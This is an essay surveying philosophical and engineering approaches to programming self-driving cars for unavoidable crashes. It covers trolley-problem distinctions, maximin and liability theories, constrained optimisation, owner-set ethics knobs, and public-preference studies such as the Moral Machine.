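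Keeling applies the distinction between doing harm and allowing it to the skidding motorcyclist. The self-driving car did nothing to cause the skid, so braking would only allow the pedestrians to die, while ramming the motorcyclist would kill him. Keeling thinks it is too demanding to require the car to kill the rider, and that there is good reason to make cars sensitive to this distinction.

In most emergencies, though, the car is itself the danger. A car that brakes too late and runs over two pedestrians has killed them rather than let them die. It is then in a position like the tram driver's, and under Foot's theory it should take the path that kills the fewest people, as a utilitarian would also say. Hübner and White reply that the software's designer is arguably more like Thomson's bystander, who comes upon a threat and decides whether to redirect it. But unlike the bystander, who had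 no part in setting the trolley in motion, the designer helped put the car on the road.

Justice Everywhere's *What, if any, harm can a self-driving car do?* describes a trolley that is taking an injured passenger to hospital when an innocent person is trapped on the track ahead. If the driver stops, the passenger will die of their injuries. If the driver carries on, the trolley will kill the person on the track. One person dies either way, yet the driver clearly has to stop, and the best explanation seems to be a constraint against doing harm. If a self-driving car takes the trolley's place, nobody is driving when the choice arises, so the constraint applies only if the people who programmed the car, or the passenger who sent it to the hospital, count as doing the harm.

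Even for a bystander, the difference between killing and letting die cannot fully explain people's judgements. Pulling the lever and pushing the man off the footbridge both mean killing one person rather than letting five die, but most people accept only pulling the lever. Voorhoeve draws this conclusion when introducing an interview with Frances Kamm, who has spent much of her career looking for a principle that fits both judgements.

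One candidate is the distinction Foot was examining, between harm as a means and harm as a side effect. Pushing the man works only if the trolley hits him, whereas pulling the lever would work just as well if the side track were empty. In *Trolley Problem Mysteries*, Kamm considers a device that stops the trolley but kills a bystander as a side effect. The bystander's death isn't the means of stopping the trolley, so the distinction would allow using the device, but many people hesitate.

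Kamm's Principle of Permissible Harm is meant to explain the hesitation. The principle allows an act that does a lesser harm if the greater good itself, or something that amounts to that good, causes the harm. It forbids the act if the harm is a means to the good, or if a mere means to the good causes the harm. The principle permits turning the trolley because, if nothing else threatens the five, its moving away from them is their being safe, and that same movement kills the one. A bomb that stops the trolley is a mere means to saving the five, so the principle forbids using it if the blast kills a bystander.

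The principle distinguishes between two manoeuvres that would look the same in a table of risks. A car that swerves away from two pedestrians and into a cyclist protects the pedestrians by the same movement that endangers the cyclist, so the principle could permit the swerve. A car that rams the skidding motorcyclist uses the impact to deflect the motorcycle, which the principle forbids. To follow the principle, a planner would need information on how each injury would come about as well as how likely it is. It would also need a further rule for picking one path, because the principle permits the swerve without requiring it. Thomson likewise thought that a bystander may turn the trolley but need not.

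### Bystanders who were never in danger

Many people who would divert the trolley still don't want cars to swerve into someone on the pavement. Lawlor (2022), in *The Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, treats this as a trolley problem in the proper sense, because the puzzle is what could justify different verdicts on two apparently similar cases. One answer comes from Hübner and White, who would let a car minimise harm among people already involved in an emergency but forbid it to draw in anyone else. The car should not, for example, drive into a roadside café to protect its own passengers or the people in other cars. A German government commission took a similar position in 2017 when it ruled out offsetting victims against one another.

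Hübner and White give two accounts of who counts as uninvolved. The first, taken from Foot, defines an uninvolved person as someone who would be unharmed if the car took no action. That person has a negative right against being killed, while the people already in the car's path have only a positive right to be saved.

The second account comes from Thomson, who imagined five workmen on the main track and one picnicker on the side track. The workmen know the danger and earn extra pay for it. The mayor, who must now decide where the trolley goes, had invited the picnicker to have lunch there and promised it was safe. Thomson thought the picnicker had the stronger claim and that the five should die. On this account, uninvolved people are those who could reasonably expect to be safe where they were and had not accepted the risks of traffic.

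The two accounts disagree about the three-option example. On the first account, the cyclist and the passenger are both uninvolved, because neither is in danger if the car brakes in its lane. The car therefore may not swerve into the cycle lane or the barrier, and has to brake. On the second account, no one in the example is uninvolved, because the cyclist and the passenger have both chosen to take part in traffic. The car should therefore minimise harm by hitting the barrier. A programmer has to choose between the accounts, a choice that Hübner and White deliberately leave open.

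The first account also has difficulty defining inaction, because a motion planner always selects a path, even when that path is braking in lane. Suppose the car has begun to pull into the cycle lane to pass a parked van when two pedestrians step out from behind it. If "no action" means finishing the manoeuvre, the cyclist is involved and the pedestrians are not, but if it means returning to the lane and braking, the pedestrians are involved and the cyclist is not. Whoever defines the default therefore determines who has the stronger right.

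The second account avoids this, and it explains a difference between bystanders and passengers that the self-interested arguments for harm minimisation leave out. In those arguments, a person who is equally likely to end up in any position counts a café customer's death the same as a passenger's. Hübner and White think surveys hide the problem because the pictures researchers show the public generally depict people who are already on the road or stepping onto it.

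### Protecting the person with the worst chance

Derek Leben, a philosopher, would keep the idea of impartial choice but change the rule that people would choose. His model is John Rawls, who asked what principles people would accept for their society from behind a veil of ignorance, without knowing who they would be in it. Harsanyi thought that such people would maximise the average. Rawls thought that they would choose by maximin and make the worst position as good as possible. Leben (2019), in *Ethics for Robots*, turns this into a procedure for cars:

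1. List everyone whom the car's action could affect and the actions open to it.
2. Estimate each person's probability of surviving each action, using crash records on such matters as speed, angle of impact and protection.
3. For each action, find the lowest of these probabilities.
4. Choose the action whose lowest probability is highest.
5. If two actions tie, delete one instance of the tied value from each and compare the next lowest. If there is nothing left to compare, choose at random.

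If s(i, a) is person i's chance of surviving action a, steps 3 and 4 amount to

a* = arg max over a of [ min over i of s(i, a) ]

In the three-option example, braking gives each pedestrian a 0.90 chance of survival, and nobody has a lower chance. Steering into the cycle lane gives the cyclist a 0.85 chance, and steering into the barrier gives the passenger a 0.88 chance. The algorithm therefore brakes, although braking has the highest expected number of deaths.

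Leben revised the tie-breaking rule. Under the earlier version, the car deleted every instance of a tied value at once, so it chose at random in a trolley case where either one person or five will certainly die. Under the new rule, known as leximin, the car deletes one death from each side. That leaves four deaths on one side and none on the other, so the car saves the five. Leben made the change because the old rule could rank two options as equal even when one was better for somebody and worse for nobody.

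The number of people at risk therefore matters to Leben's car only when the worst prospects are exactly equal. Philosophical Disquisitions' *How to Build and Rawlsian Algorithm for Self-Driving Cars* (2017) gives a case in which a car can hit four pedestrians, leaving each with a 5% chance of survival, or hit a wall, leaving its passenger with a 1% chance. Under the algorithm, the car hits the pedestrians, but it would hit the wall if the two percentages were swapped. In the three-option example, the car would still brake to spare one passenger a 12% risk of death if braking put twenty pedestrians at a 10% risk each, which means accepting two expected deaths to avoid 0.12.

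Keeling disputes the step from the veil of ignorance to maximin, partly by using an axiom of expected utility theory. Suppose someone prefers A to B and B to C. According to the axiom, if the probability ε is small enough, the person would prefer a gamble that gives A with probability 1 − ε and C with probability ε to having B for certain. Anyone who crosses a road to buy better bread accepts a gamble like this. Maximin rules out the gamble however small ε is, because its worst outcome, C, is worse than B.

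An invented choice between two rules for a million people shows a problem with Leben's use of maximin. Under the first rule, one person has a 10% chance of survival and everyone else has 99%. Under the second, everyone has 11%. Maximin selects the second rule because its lowest chance of survival is higher. It is hard to believe that self-interested people who didn't know which of the million they were would choose it.

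Keeling also questions what the algorithm distributes. Rawls's principle concerns primary goods, such as rights, income and opportunities, which people want whatever their other aims. Survival is plausibly a primary good, but a probability of survival may not be. If it isn't, the people behind the veil are choosing between gambles over a good, and Rawls's argument needs an extra step. Keeling adds that with complete information leximin would save the larger group. If braking is certain to kill two pedestrians and hitting the barrier is certain to kill the passenger, Leben's car hits the barrier. But it would brake and hit the pedestrians if braking gave each of them even a 1% chance of survival.

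According to Philosophical Disquisitions, Leben replies to the complaint about numbers that people who took the veil of ignorance seriously might find the result less strange, and that every moral rule leads to strange results if a machine follows it consistently. The second reply is probably true, but it gives no reason to accept these particular results.

The algorithm also has the problem of the motorcyclist with the helmet, because it protects a rider without one, who has a lower chance of survival. Leben considers it silly to fear that people will stop wearing helmets. He answers the charge of unfairness by saying that the car does not "target" anyone and that whatever rule people would choose behind the veil is fair by definition. The second reply depends on the argument that they would choose leximin. The algorithm also ignores responsibility, which is the basis of a careful rider's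 complaint.

### Who created the danger

The people on the tracks in a standard trolley case are equally innocent. Nyholm reports that Kamm identified this as an important difference from real crashes, where some people may be more liable to harm because the danger is their fault. Kauppinen's *Who Should Bear the Risk When Self-Driving Vehicles Crash?* builds a theory of crash programming on the same point.

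In Kauppinen's main case, three students racing each other home from a party jump over a wall and land in front of a truck. The driver, Ricky, cannot stop in time and can avoid them only by steering onto the footpath, where Sven is walking back to work after lunch. Minimising harm would mean hitting Sven. Kauppinen thinks this would be wrong, because the students took a risk and the resulting harm shouldn't fall on someone who took none.

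In a companion case, three runners in the Stockholm marathon follow misleading signs off the closed route and into traffic, with good reason to believe the road is clear. They cause the danger just as the students do, but they are not responsible for it. All four people therefore have equally strong rights, and the driver should steer towards the one.

Under Kauppinen's test, a person is responsible if they acted voluntarily, had an alternative that was not unreasonably burdensome, and were in a position to know that the action carried a non-negligible risk of creating such a situation. Someone who meets the test is liable to harm, meaning that they lose their right not to suffer that particular harm, even if they don't deserve it and are not to blame for anything. Anyone able to shift a risk from a non-liable person to a liable one should presumptively do so, ideally in proportion to how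 responsible each person is.

Even a careful passenger is slightly liable by this test. Kauppinen imagines a well-maintained self-driving car that goes out of control through freak circumstances and must either hit a sunbather in a park or crash into a ravine with its user inside. The user chose to travel in a heavy, fast machine, knowing that such machines sometimes endanger others, while the sunbather took no comparable risk. A human driver might be entitled to put their own life first, but the programmer is a third party with no such entitlement, so the car should by default put more of the risk on its user. Kauppinen suggests that a car could reflect a small difference in liability by choosing between the two paths at random, with unequal odds.

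Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin argue that the user is not responsible, because the user did the same as every other owner of such a car and was merely unlucky. Kauppinen answers that bad luck removes blame but not liability, because somebody must bear the burden and the issue is who should fairly do so. This seems right for an adult who chose the trip for convenience, but it is much less convincing for a child who did not choose the trip or for someone too ill to travel in any other way.

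The theory also has an awkward implication for Keeling's motorcyclist. People who ride motorcycles know that they can endanger others, so even a careful rider is slightly liable, while the pedestrians on the pavement are not liable at all. This creates a presumption that a car should ram the motorcycle if doing so would shift the risk from the crowd to the rider. Keeling thinks the car has no duty to do this. Kauppinen could reply that the presumption is overridden when the person is barely responsible and the act is a killing. But then the difference between killing and letting die would decide the case, rather than responsibility.

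A car would have to establish all this in the time it takes to brake. The students and the marathon runners make the same movements but differ in what they knew and could have known. Kauppinen considers people fairly good at judging this. For example, we resent a passenger who carelessly shoves us on the underground, but not one who lost their balance. Kauppinen thinks present and near-future cars cannot make this judgement. Better perception would help only partly, because some of the deciding facts, such as a misleading sign around the corner, are outside the car's view.

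A car could more easily detect whether someone is breaking a traffic rule. The Ethics Centre describes a driver who plays "chicken" by driving on the wrong side of the road, straight at a self-driving car, and raises the possibility of adjusting harm minimisation for whether people are obeying the law. But law-breaking is a poor guide to fault. The marathon runners jump over a traffic barrier, and a four-year-old who runs into the road is no more reckless than they are.

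Another possibility is to apply one policy to all cases instead of judging individuals. In the Oxford Uehiro Centre's *The Tunnel Problem*, Roger Crisp argues that a car should normally sacrifice its user for an innocent child, since few people would call that choice wrong and many would call the alternative unjust killing. The case for driving on is much stronger if someone has stepped out on purpose to make the car swerve. If cars cannot tell the two cases apart, Crisp suggests, perhaps they should always drive on, so that nobody can exploit them. The innocent child would then be killed because of other people's malice, which is the kind of unfairness that theories of liability are meant to prevent.

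Kauppinen concludes that there is some reason to keep software from driving where it must deal with many people, and that this reason must be weighed against the lives the software saves. The reason looks weak. A driver like Ricky may recognise drunken students at a glance, but a startled driver seldom has time to use that recognition to choose a path deliberately. Any injustice in these rare cases must also be weighed against a large fall in crashes of every kind.

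### Constraints, costs and paths that break every rule

The engineers Chris Gerdes and Sarah Thornton showed in 2015 how such views could enter a planner. They observed that the two main families of moral theory correspond to the two parts of an optimisation problem. A consequentialist concern becomes a cost, and a deontological rule becomes a hard constraint:

minimise J(τ), subject to g(τ) ≤ 0

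Here J is the total cost of path τ, and g measures how far the path goes beyond the limit. Hübner and White's proposal fits this form, with expected harm as J and the protection of uninvolved people as g. If the limit is that nobody outside the car's lane may face more than a 1% risk of death, it rules out the cycle-lane path in the three-option example, and the planner compares only braking and the barrier.

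Hübner and White see a practical advantage in fixed limits. Other road users can more easily predict a car that never swerves into a neighbouring lane than one that sometimes does so after a complicated calculation. Investigators can also more easily see why a car with fixed limits acted as it did.

The optimiser has no solution to return when every possible path breaks a constraint. Suppose the limit is a 1% risk of death for any person, and a child runs into the road while cyclists are riding on both sides of the car. If every path puts someone above that limit, the designers must have decided beforehand what the car will do.

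When a car cannot satisfy every constraint, its designers could have it brake as hard as it can, or they could rank the constraints and drop the least important first. LexBlog describes an early Google car that gave first priority to avoiding pedestrians and cyclists, second to avoiding other vehicles and third to avoiding fixed objects. Gerdes and Thornton proposed rules in the same order. Under such a ranking, the car would hit a parked van before a person, but the ranking doesn't help when there are people on every path.

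Kauppinen sketches a finer ranking for cases in which nobody is liable, with about five classes of harm, from death down to damage to replaceable property. The car first minimises the probability of death, and takes permanent disability into account only when that probability is negligible. This prevents a large number of small losses from outweighing a grave one. A driver should not permanently damage a cyclist's arm, for example, to save a thousand parked cars from a rockslide. But someone has to define "negligible", and above that threshold the ranking has the same problem as Klampfer's.

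The usual engineering remedy is to soften the constraint:

minimise J(τ) + w × z, subject to g(τ) ≤ z and z ≥ 0

Here z is the amount by which the path exceeds the limit, and w is the penalty per unit of excess. The planner now always finds an answer, but exceeding the limit only adds to a path's cost and no longer rules the path out. In the three-option example, the cycle-lane path exceeds the 1% limit by 0.14, so if w is 2, its cost rises from 0.16 to 0.44. If there were no barrier to swerve into, the car would brake, at a cost of 0.20. With five pedestrians in the road instead of two, each with the same 10% risk, braking would cost 0.50 and the car would enter the cycle lane. However large w is, enough pedestrians would make the car enter the cycle lane, though a larger w raises the number needed.

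Leben's rule changes in a similar way when it becomes part of a planner. In one version Leben describes, each obstacle repels the car with a strength that depends on the risk to the worst-off person in a collision, while the destination attracts it. The planner adds these forces together. Leben admits that a strong enough pull towards the destination could then override a moral reason to keep away from an obstacle, and accepts this as a drawback of the theory. The rule was meant to avoid adding up harms to different people, but this version still weighs the worst harm against the benefit of arriving.

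Hard constraints may do more good before an emergency than during one. A planner that must always keep at least one acceptable path open has to slow down beside a row of parked cars, because at full speed it would have no acceptable path if a child stepped out. Once a crash is unavoidable, the same constraint may rule out every option and so give the planner no way to choose between them.

### Rights as terms in a utility function

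Since constraints so often end up as penalties in the objective, they could be put there from the start. *Towards Societally Aligned Decision-Making for Automated Vehicles* (Gros, 2026) develops an "augmented utilitarianism" for this purpose, with a utility function that includes more than the usual outcomes. Kauppinen also believes a sophisticated consequentialism could accommodate everything in the liability theory. The method is to treat a rights violation as bad in itself and subtract that badness from the value of the outcome.

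Suppose a reckless human driver is about to mount the pavement and kill five people, and a self-driving car can block the way only by running over another person on the pavement. A car that minimised the total number of rights violations would kill that person, since one violation is better than five. Defenders of rights reject this. To match their verdict, the car's objective function must give special weight to violations that the car itself commits. The value of an outcome then depends on who brought it about, so the function no longer ranks outcomes from an impartial point of view, which was the original attraction of utilitarianism.

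The size of the penalty is a problem too. An infinite penalty would stop the car from moving, just as a ban on imposing any risk would, while a finite one can be outweighed by a large enough benefit. Some defenders of rights can accept that, and Kauppinen allows that it may be permissible to harm a non-liable person to avert a catastrophe. But they would want to argue about where the threshold lies, and in a utility function the threshold depends on a weight that engineers may have chosen for other reasons.

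Fault is harder still to express as a weight. Suppose a car counts harm to a reckless person at half the normal rate. The three students then count as 1.5 people, and the car hits Sven. At a quarter of the normal rate they count as 0.75, and the car spares him, but five students would count as 1.25, and it would hit him again. No fixed weight above zero protects Sven from a group of any size, and a weight of zero would let the car kill a reckless person to spare him a bruise. Kauppinen's theory avoids both results because it holds that the students have lost a right against this particular harm, without making their lives worth less.

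If survival chances can take any value, no formula that gives each path a single number can rank all possible paths as Leben's leximin rule does. An engineer can come close by giving very large weight to the worst-off person, and the two rankings may never differ for the few hundred paths that a planner compares at one moment.

With enough adjustment, a utility function could probably match most of what defenders of rights want in the cases its designers thought of. But an engineer who tunes a penalty until the car spares Sven has reproduced a verdict without the reason for it, so the penalty is no guide to cases the designers did not foresee, such as when the person on the footpath is a road worker or the students are fleeing an attack. A constraint would also let a manufacturer promise pedestrians that its cars will never steer onto an occupied pavement to save someone else. A penalty rules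 out that promise, because the cars may do so if enough other people are in danger.

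## The case for letting owners or the public choose

Utilitarians and their critics both leave some numbers undecided, such as how many broken legs are as bad as a death, or how much risk a car may impose on an uninvolved cyclist. Reasonable people will choose different numbers. Some people argue that a setting becomes legitimate when those who must live with it have chosen it. Some supporters of this view would let each owner decide, and others would ask the whole public.

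### Consent and the owner

In *You Should Have a Say in Your Robot Car's Code of Ethics*, Millar (2014) compares the designer of a self-driving car with a doctor. Doctors used to make important decisions for their patients and often deceived them. They now need the patient's informed consent, even though they know more about the treatment, because the choice also depends on what the patient values. A passenger's choice whether to die for a child in a tunnel also depends on deep moral commitments. Millar suggests that the law could treat a manufacturer's failure to ask the user as a kind of product defect. According to the Oxford blog Practical Ethics, Millar concludes that buyers should be permitted to choose their own ethics setting.

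The analogy supports only part of this conclusion. Patients can accept or refuse what happens to their own bodies, so by analogy owners have a good claim to decide how much of their own safety the car may give up. But a patient can't consent on behalf of an organ donor, and the child in the tunnel hasn't agreed to anything. Millar can reply that nobody has time to ask the child, and that the designer has no better claim to decide than the passenger. That may be true, but lawmakers could still have a better claim than either.

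Owners and passengers are also often different people. A parent can't consent on a teenager's behalf simply by owning the car, and robotaxis are owned by companies. To respect the consent of the people at risk, a taxi service would have to ask passengers to choose a setting when they book.

### A knob from altruist to egoist

Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor (2017), in *The Ethical Knob*, worked out how owner choice might operate in practice and in law. They imagine a control in the car with three settings. The altruist setting puts other people's lives first, the egoist setting puts the passengers first, and the impartial setting counts everyone equally. In three standard emergencies, the car would behave as follows:

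| The car must endanger | Altruist | Impartial | Egoist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several pedestrians or one passer-by | Hits the passer-by | Hits the passer-by | Hits the passer-by |
| One pedestrian or its passenger | Sacrifices the passenger | Follows a default or chooses at random | Hits the pedestrian |
| Several pedestrians or its passenger | Sacrifices the passenger | Sacrifices the passenger | Hits the pedestrians |

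The knob makes no difference in the first emergency, because the passenger is in no danger and the car simply minimises deaths.

Contissa and colleagues' main argument for the knob is legal. A human driver who could survive only by killing a pedestrian can often plead necessity. The defence generally requires a present danger that the driver did not voluntarily cause and could not otherwise avoid, and a proportionate response. A programmer who makes the same choice is in no danger, so it is doubtful whether the defence applies. Contissa and colleagues think that no legal system could accept a programmer's decision to kill several pedestrians to save one passenger. If the passenger sets the knob, the person choosing is also the person in danger, so the defence may be available, though the passenger might still have to pay compensation.

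A weak point in this argument is that the passenger sets the knob before the trip. Contissa and colleagues accept that a passenger who chooses in advance cannot claim, as a human driver can, to have only let the car continue on its course. Choosing in advance also seems to weaken the plea of necessity, since nobody is in present danger while the car is parked in the driveway. Lin, in *Here's a terrible idea*, adds that an injury caused by the owner's setting may count as premeditated if the owner foresaw it. An owner could then be worse off legally than a human driver who panicked. Lin also objects that the setting only passes responsibility from the manufacturer to the customer, without helping anyone meet it.

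Three settings are too few for a planner that works with probabilities, so Contissa and colleagues also describe a continuous knob. Its position, x, is the weight of a passenger's life, and 1 − x is the weight of anyone else's. For each option, the car multiplies each person's chance of dying by the weight of that person's life and adds the results, then takes the option with the lowest total. Suppose that x is 0.6, that swerving has a 50% chance of killing the passenger, and that driving on has a 90% chance of killing a pedestrian. Swerving scores 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 and driving on scores 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36, so the car swerves. If the pedestrian's risk were 70%, driving on would score 0.28 and the car would drive on, whereas an impartial car (x = 0.5) would still swerve.

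In the earlier example with two pedestrians, a cyclist and a barrier, the car steers into the barrier when the knob is set to 0.5. At 0.6 the cycle lane scores lowest, at 0.066, compared with 0.072 for the barrier and 0.080 for braking, so the car swerves towards the cyclist. At 0.9 it brakes and endangers the pedestrians. An owner who turns the knob slightly towards self-protection therefore also shifts the risk to the cyclist, probably without knowing it. The analogy with medical consent does not justify letting owners choose between strangers.

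Contissa and colleagues would not allow every setting. A car set to 0.95 would choose the certain death of a pedestrian over a 10% risk to its passenger, and they doubt that this could be legal. They would let each legal system decide how much selfishness to permit, and they expect insurers to charge selfish owners more. A manufacturer that offered an illegal setting would share the liability. These limits make the proposal more plausible, but they leave the most important moral decision to legislators or courts, and owners choose only within the permitted range. Gogoll and Müller favour a mandatory setting, which would leave owners no choice.

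### What people approve of and what they would buy

Perhaps other people who share the risk should also have a say in the choice, and surveys are one way to find out what they want. For *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2015) ran six online surveys of US residents between June and November 2015. They recruited respondents through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, and paid them 25 cents each. They excluded anyone who failed a simple question about the scenario, typically about 10% of the sample.

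| Study | Respondents | What the researchers asked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 182 | Is it more moral to sacrifice one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians? | 76% said yes |
| 2 | 451 | Should the car sacrifice its passenger to save between 1 and 100 pedestrians? | 23% approved when it would save one, and approval rose with the number saved |
| 3 | 259 | How likely are you to buy a car that would sacrifice you and a relative to save more people? | Median of 19 out of 100, against 50 for a car that protects its passengers |
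| 4 | 267 | How would you divide 100 points among several crash algorithms? | Sacrificing the passenger to save ten got a median of 50 for morality, 50 for other people's cars and 33 for one's own |
| 5 | 376 | Should the law enforce such sacrifices? | Average agreement was below the midpoint in every scenario |
| 6 | 393 | How likely are you to buy a self-driving car if the government imposes this rule? | Median of 21 out of 100, against 59 without the rule |

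Respondents in the first study also rated how cars should be programmed, on a scale from 0 (protect the passenger at all costs) to 100 (minimise casualties). The median was 85. In the third study, people still leaned towards sacrifice when they imagined a family member beside them in the car, though less strongly than when they imagined themselves alone.

Bonnefon and colleagues call this a social dilemma, because people want others to have harm-minimising cars but would rather ride in protective ones. They conclude that regulation may be necessary, but may also lead to more deaths if it delays the adoption of safer cars. Their findings also make it harder to argue that choice makes a setting legitimate, because people gave one answer when asked what was moral and another when asked what they would buy. The conflict remains even if the buying answers are set aside as self-interested, because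 people also opposed a law requiring harm minimisation when asked as citizens. A government that wanted to follow public opinion could cite these surveys for harm minimisation or against imposing it.

The second study also suggests that the respondents were not utilitarians. With one life on each side, a utilitarian would be indifferent, but only 23% approved of sacrificing the passenger. Most people seem to give passengers some priority but drop it when enough other lives are at stake, which is close to the slight partiality Klampfer would permit.

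The purchase figures deserve less confidence than the moral judgements. Respondents were considering a car that nobody could yet buy, and they had just read a scenario in which it killed them. Bonnefon and colleagues warn that the gap between the two reflects public feeling while the issue was very new and may not last.

### Forty million decisions

The six surveys covered fewer than 2,000 Americans and a few trade-offs. To measure more trade-offs in more countries, the same three researchers and several colleagues launched a website called the Moral Machine in June 2016. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) analysed 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries, dependencies and territories.

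Visitors saw drawings of a self-driving car that could not avoid killing one of two groups, and clicked on the outcome they preferred. Each group had between one and five characters, of 20 types that included a baby in a stroller, a doctor, an executive, a homeless person, a criminal and a dog. The scenarios varied nine factors:

- humans or pets
- more lives or fewer
- the young or the elderly
- people of higher or lower social status
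- fit or less fit people
- women or men
- people crossing legally or illegally
- pedestrians or passengers
- staying on course or swerving

A session had 13 dilemmas. One was entirely random, and the other 12 included two focused on each of the first six factors. The software varied the other three factors at random.

Random variation makes it possible to separate the factors. For each one, Awad and colleagues calculated an average marginal component effect, or AMCE. For age, this is

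AMCE(age) = P(spared | young) − P(spared | elderly)

averaged over all the combinations of other features. The result was 0.49. In a dilemma between a young group and an elderly one, exactly one group survives, so a gap of 0.49 means that respondents spared the young about 75% of the time. The figure cannot show whether three quarters of people always spare the young or whether everyone does so three times out of four. For a theory that bases legitimacy on agreement the difference matters, because in the first case a quarter of the public firmly rejects the rule.

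The strongest preferences were for sparing humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the elderly. Respondents also tended to spare people crossing legally, women, fit people and people of high status. They had only weak preferences for sparing pedestrians over passengers and for staying on course. Almost 493,000 people completed an optional questionnaire about themselves, and none of the nine preferences reversed when these respondents were grouped by age, education, gender, income, politics or religion. For example, men and women both favoured sparing women, though women did so more strongly.

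Countries differed more. Awad and colleagues took the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents, described each by its nine AMCEs and grouped those with similar profiles. Three clusters emerged:

- **Western:** North America and much of Europe.
- **Eastern:** countries such as Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia.
- **Southern:** Latin America, along with France and some places with a history of French influence.

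The preference for sparing the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster and stronger in the Southern one. Southern respondents also had a notably strong preference for sparing women and a weaker preference for sparing humans over pets. People in countries with greater economic inequality were more inclined to spare those of high status, and people in countries with stronger rule of law were less inclined to spare pedestrians who crossed illegally. A manufacturer that wanted to follow public preferences would have to decide which country's or region's to use, and perhaps whether a car should change its weights when it crosses a border.

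The respondents were also self-selected, having visited a website that many people treated as a game. Awad and colleagues acknowledge that the sample may not match any country's population and say that policymakers shouldn't treat the results as final. They also point out that the differences between countries fit known cultural and economic patterns. This is good evidence that the answers weren't random, but weaker evidence of how strong any preference is. If young, well-connected people everywhere cared less about the old than their neighbours did, the survey could find much the same differences between countries while overstating each country's preference for sparing the young over the old.

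### When people may choose equal treatment

The Moral Machine gave visitors no way to say that age or gender should not count. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, tested how much this mattered. In their first study, 2,352 people in the United States and Britain answered simple questions about eight of the nine factors, all but the one about pets. About half had to choose which group the car should save. Their answers closely matched the Moral Machine's worldwide results, replicating them in a different and more representative sample.

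The other respondents could also choose to treat both groups equally, and most did. When people had to choose between men and women, 87.7% saved the women, but 97.9% chose equal treatment when it was available. About 80% wanted cars to treat children and elderly people equally. Equal treatment was the most common answer for every factor except the number of lives.

The Moral Machine team replied that the wording had favoured this result. The first two options described killing one group to save another, while the third described only treating lives equally. The team noted that one could just as accurately call the third option killing children and elderly people indiscriminately. Bigman and Gray had anticipated part of this objection. In a second study, their third option was for the car to decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Large majorities still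 chose it for gender (92.6%), fitness (88.8%) and status (84.7%), but 53.1% now preferred to spare people who obeyed the law. In a third study, 89.9% preferred a car that considered only features of the situation, such as the number of lives, over one that also considered personal features.

The team also had unpublished data from sliders that visitors could adjust after the 13 dilemmas. Each factor had its own slider, and the midpoint meant equal treatment. Among 585,531 users, the preferences for humans, for more lives, for the young and for people crossing legally stayed strong. For gender and fitness, the most common answer was equal treatment. Answers clearly reversed only on social status, where people who had spared executives over homeless people in the dilemmas said on the sliders that status should not count. However, each slider started near the user's estimated preference rather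 than at the midpoint, which may have pulled some answers towards the earlier choices.

The results of both methods support saving more lives and ignoring gender, fitness and status, but they differ on age, where the wording seems to affect the answer most. An engineer could follow the points of agreement by counting people and leaving personal features out of the objective, much as Geisslinger and colleagues did with age and gender. Bigman and Gray support this approach with a thought experiment about race. If the website had made people choose between black and white pedestrians, the totals might well have revealed a racial bias, but that wouldn't mean anyone wanted racist cars on the road.

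### From answers to a voting rule

Some researchers wanted to use the answers to make decisions as well as to study opinion. Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, argue that society can automate ethical choices without first agreeing on the true moral principles. They used 18.3 million Moral Machine comparisons from 1.3 million people, whom they call voters. Their method has four steps:

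1. Collect each voter's choices between pairs of outcomes.
2. Fit a model that predicts how that voter would compare any two outcomes.
3. Combine all the models into one.
4. In an emergency, use the combined model to find the option that the voters would elect.

They describe each outcome x by 23 features, such as the number of girls, whether the victims are passengers, and whether they were crossing legally. Each voter i has a list of weights, β(i), one for each feature. Multiplying the features by the weights and adding up the results gives the value of the outcome to that voter. The model then predicts a choice between outcomes x and z with

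P(i prefers x to z) = Φ(β(i)·x − β(i)·z)

where Φ turns a difference in value into a probability. If the two values are equal, the probability is 50%, and if x is ahead by 1, it is about 84%. To combine the models, Noothigattu and colleagues take the average of all the voters' weights. In an emergency, the car scores each option with the average weights and picks the highest.

They prove a theorem that connects this calculation to voting. If the combined model describes society's preferences, the highest-scoring option wins, or at least ties, under any voting rule that treats all voters alike, treats all options alike, and never hurts an option for moving up in people's rankings. Most familiar voting rules meet these conditions, so designers need not choose between them. *Classes of Aggregation Rules for Ethical Decision Making in Automated Systems* (2022) likewise finds many suitable rules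 for models of this kind.

The theorem doesn't cover the averaging step. Suppose, with invented numbers, two voters each prefer option A with a lead of 1, and a third prefers option B with a lead of 3. Two of the three would most likely vote for A, but the average lead is one third in favour of B, so the car chooses B. In this model, voters whose answers are very consistent have large weights, so someone who always applies one crude rule can count for more than someone who finds the dilemmas hard.

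Such conflicts seem to be rare in the data. In 3,000 test cases, the averaged model picked the same winner as a vote among the individual models 98.2% of the time with two options and 95.1% with ten. This tests only the shortcut, not whether the individual models represent the voters. Each voter had answered only about 14 questions. In a simulation with 20 invented voters, even 30 answers per voter produced the right winner only 84.3% of the time. Noothigattu and colleagues expect much of the noise to cancel out across many voters. They also describe a project with a Pittsburgh food charity in which a few dozen donors, recipients and volunteers gave up to 100 answers each. Models of these voters correctly predicted their choices in about 90% of comparisons.

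The finished system is an objective function that adds up weighted features, as a utilitarian planner adds up weighted injuries, but its weights measure voters' preferences rather than the severity of injuries. It has no hard constraints, so a large enough group can outweigh any protection that voters wanted to give an individual. Noothigattu and colleagues would use it only when the car has no technical way to avoid the dilemma and the law doesn't settle what it should do. They also admit that the data lack probabilities and degrees of injury, which a real planner would need.

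### Whether a poll can license a killing

The philosopher John Harris, who devised the survival lottery, attacked the whole project in a 2020 reply, *The Immoral Machine*. He accused the researchers of treating the public's preferences as moral permission to program cars accordingly. Harris argued that if killing an old man is wrong, it remains wrong even when most people would rather he died than a young man.

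Awad and colleagues wrote that public preferences "should not necessarily be the primary arbiter of ethical policy". They thought policymakers could learn from opinion polls which rules people will tolerate and which decisions will need explaining. The German commission's 2017 rules, for example, forbid distinctions by age. A government that adopts such rules should expect an outcry when a car kills a child to spare an adult, and should be ready to explain its reasons.

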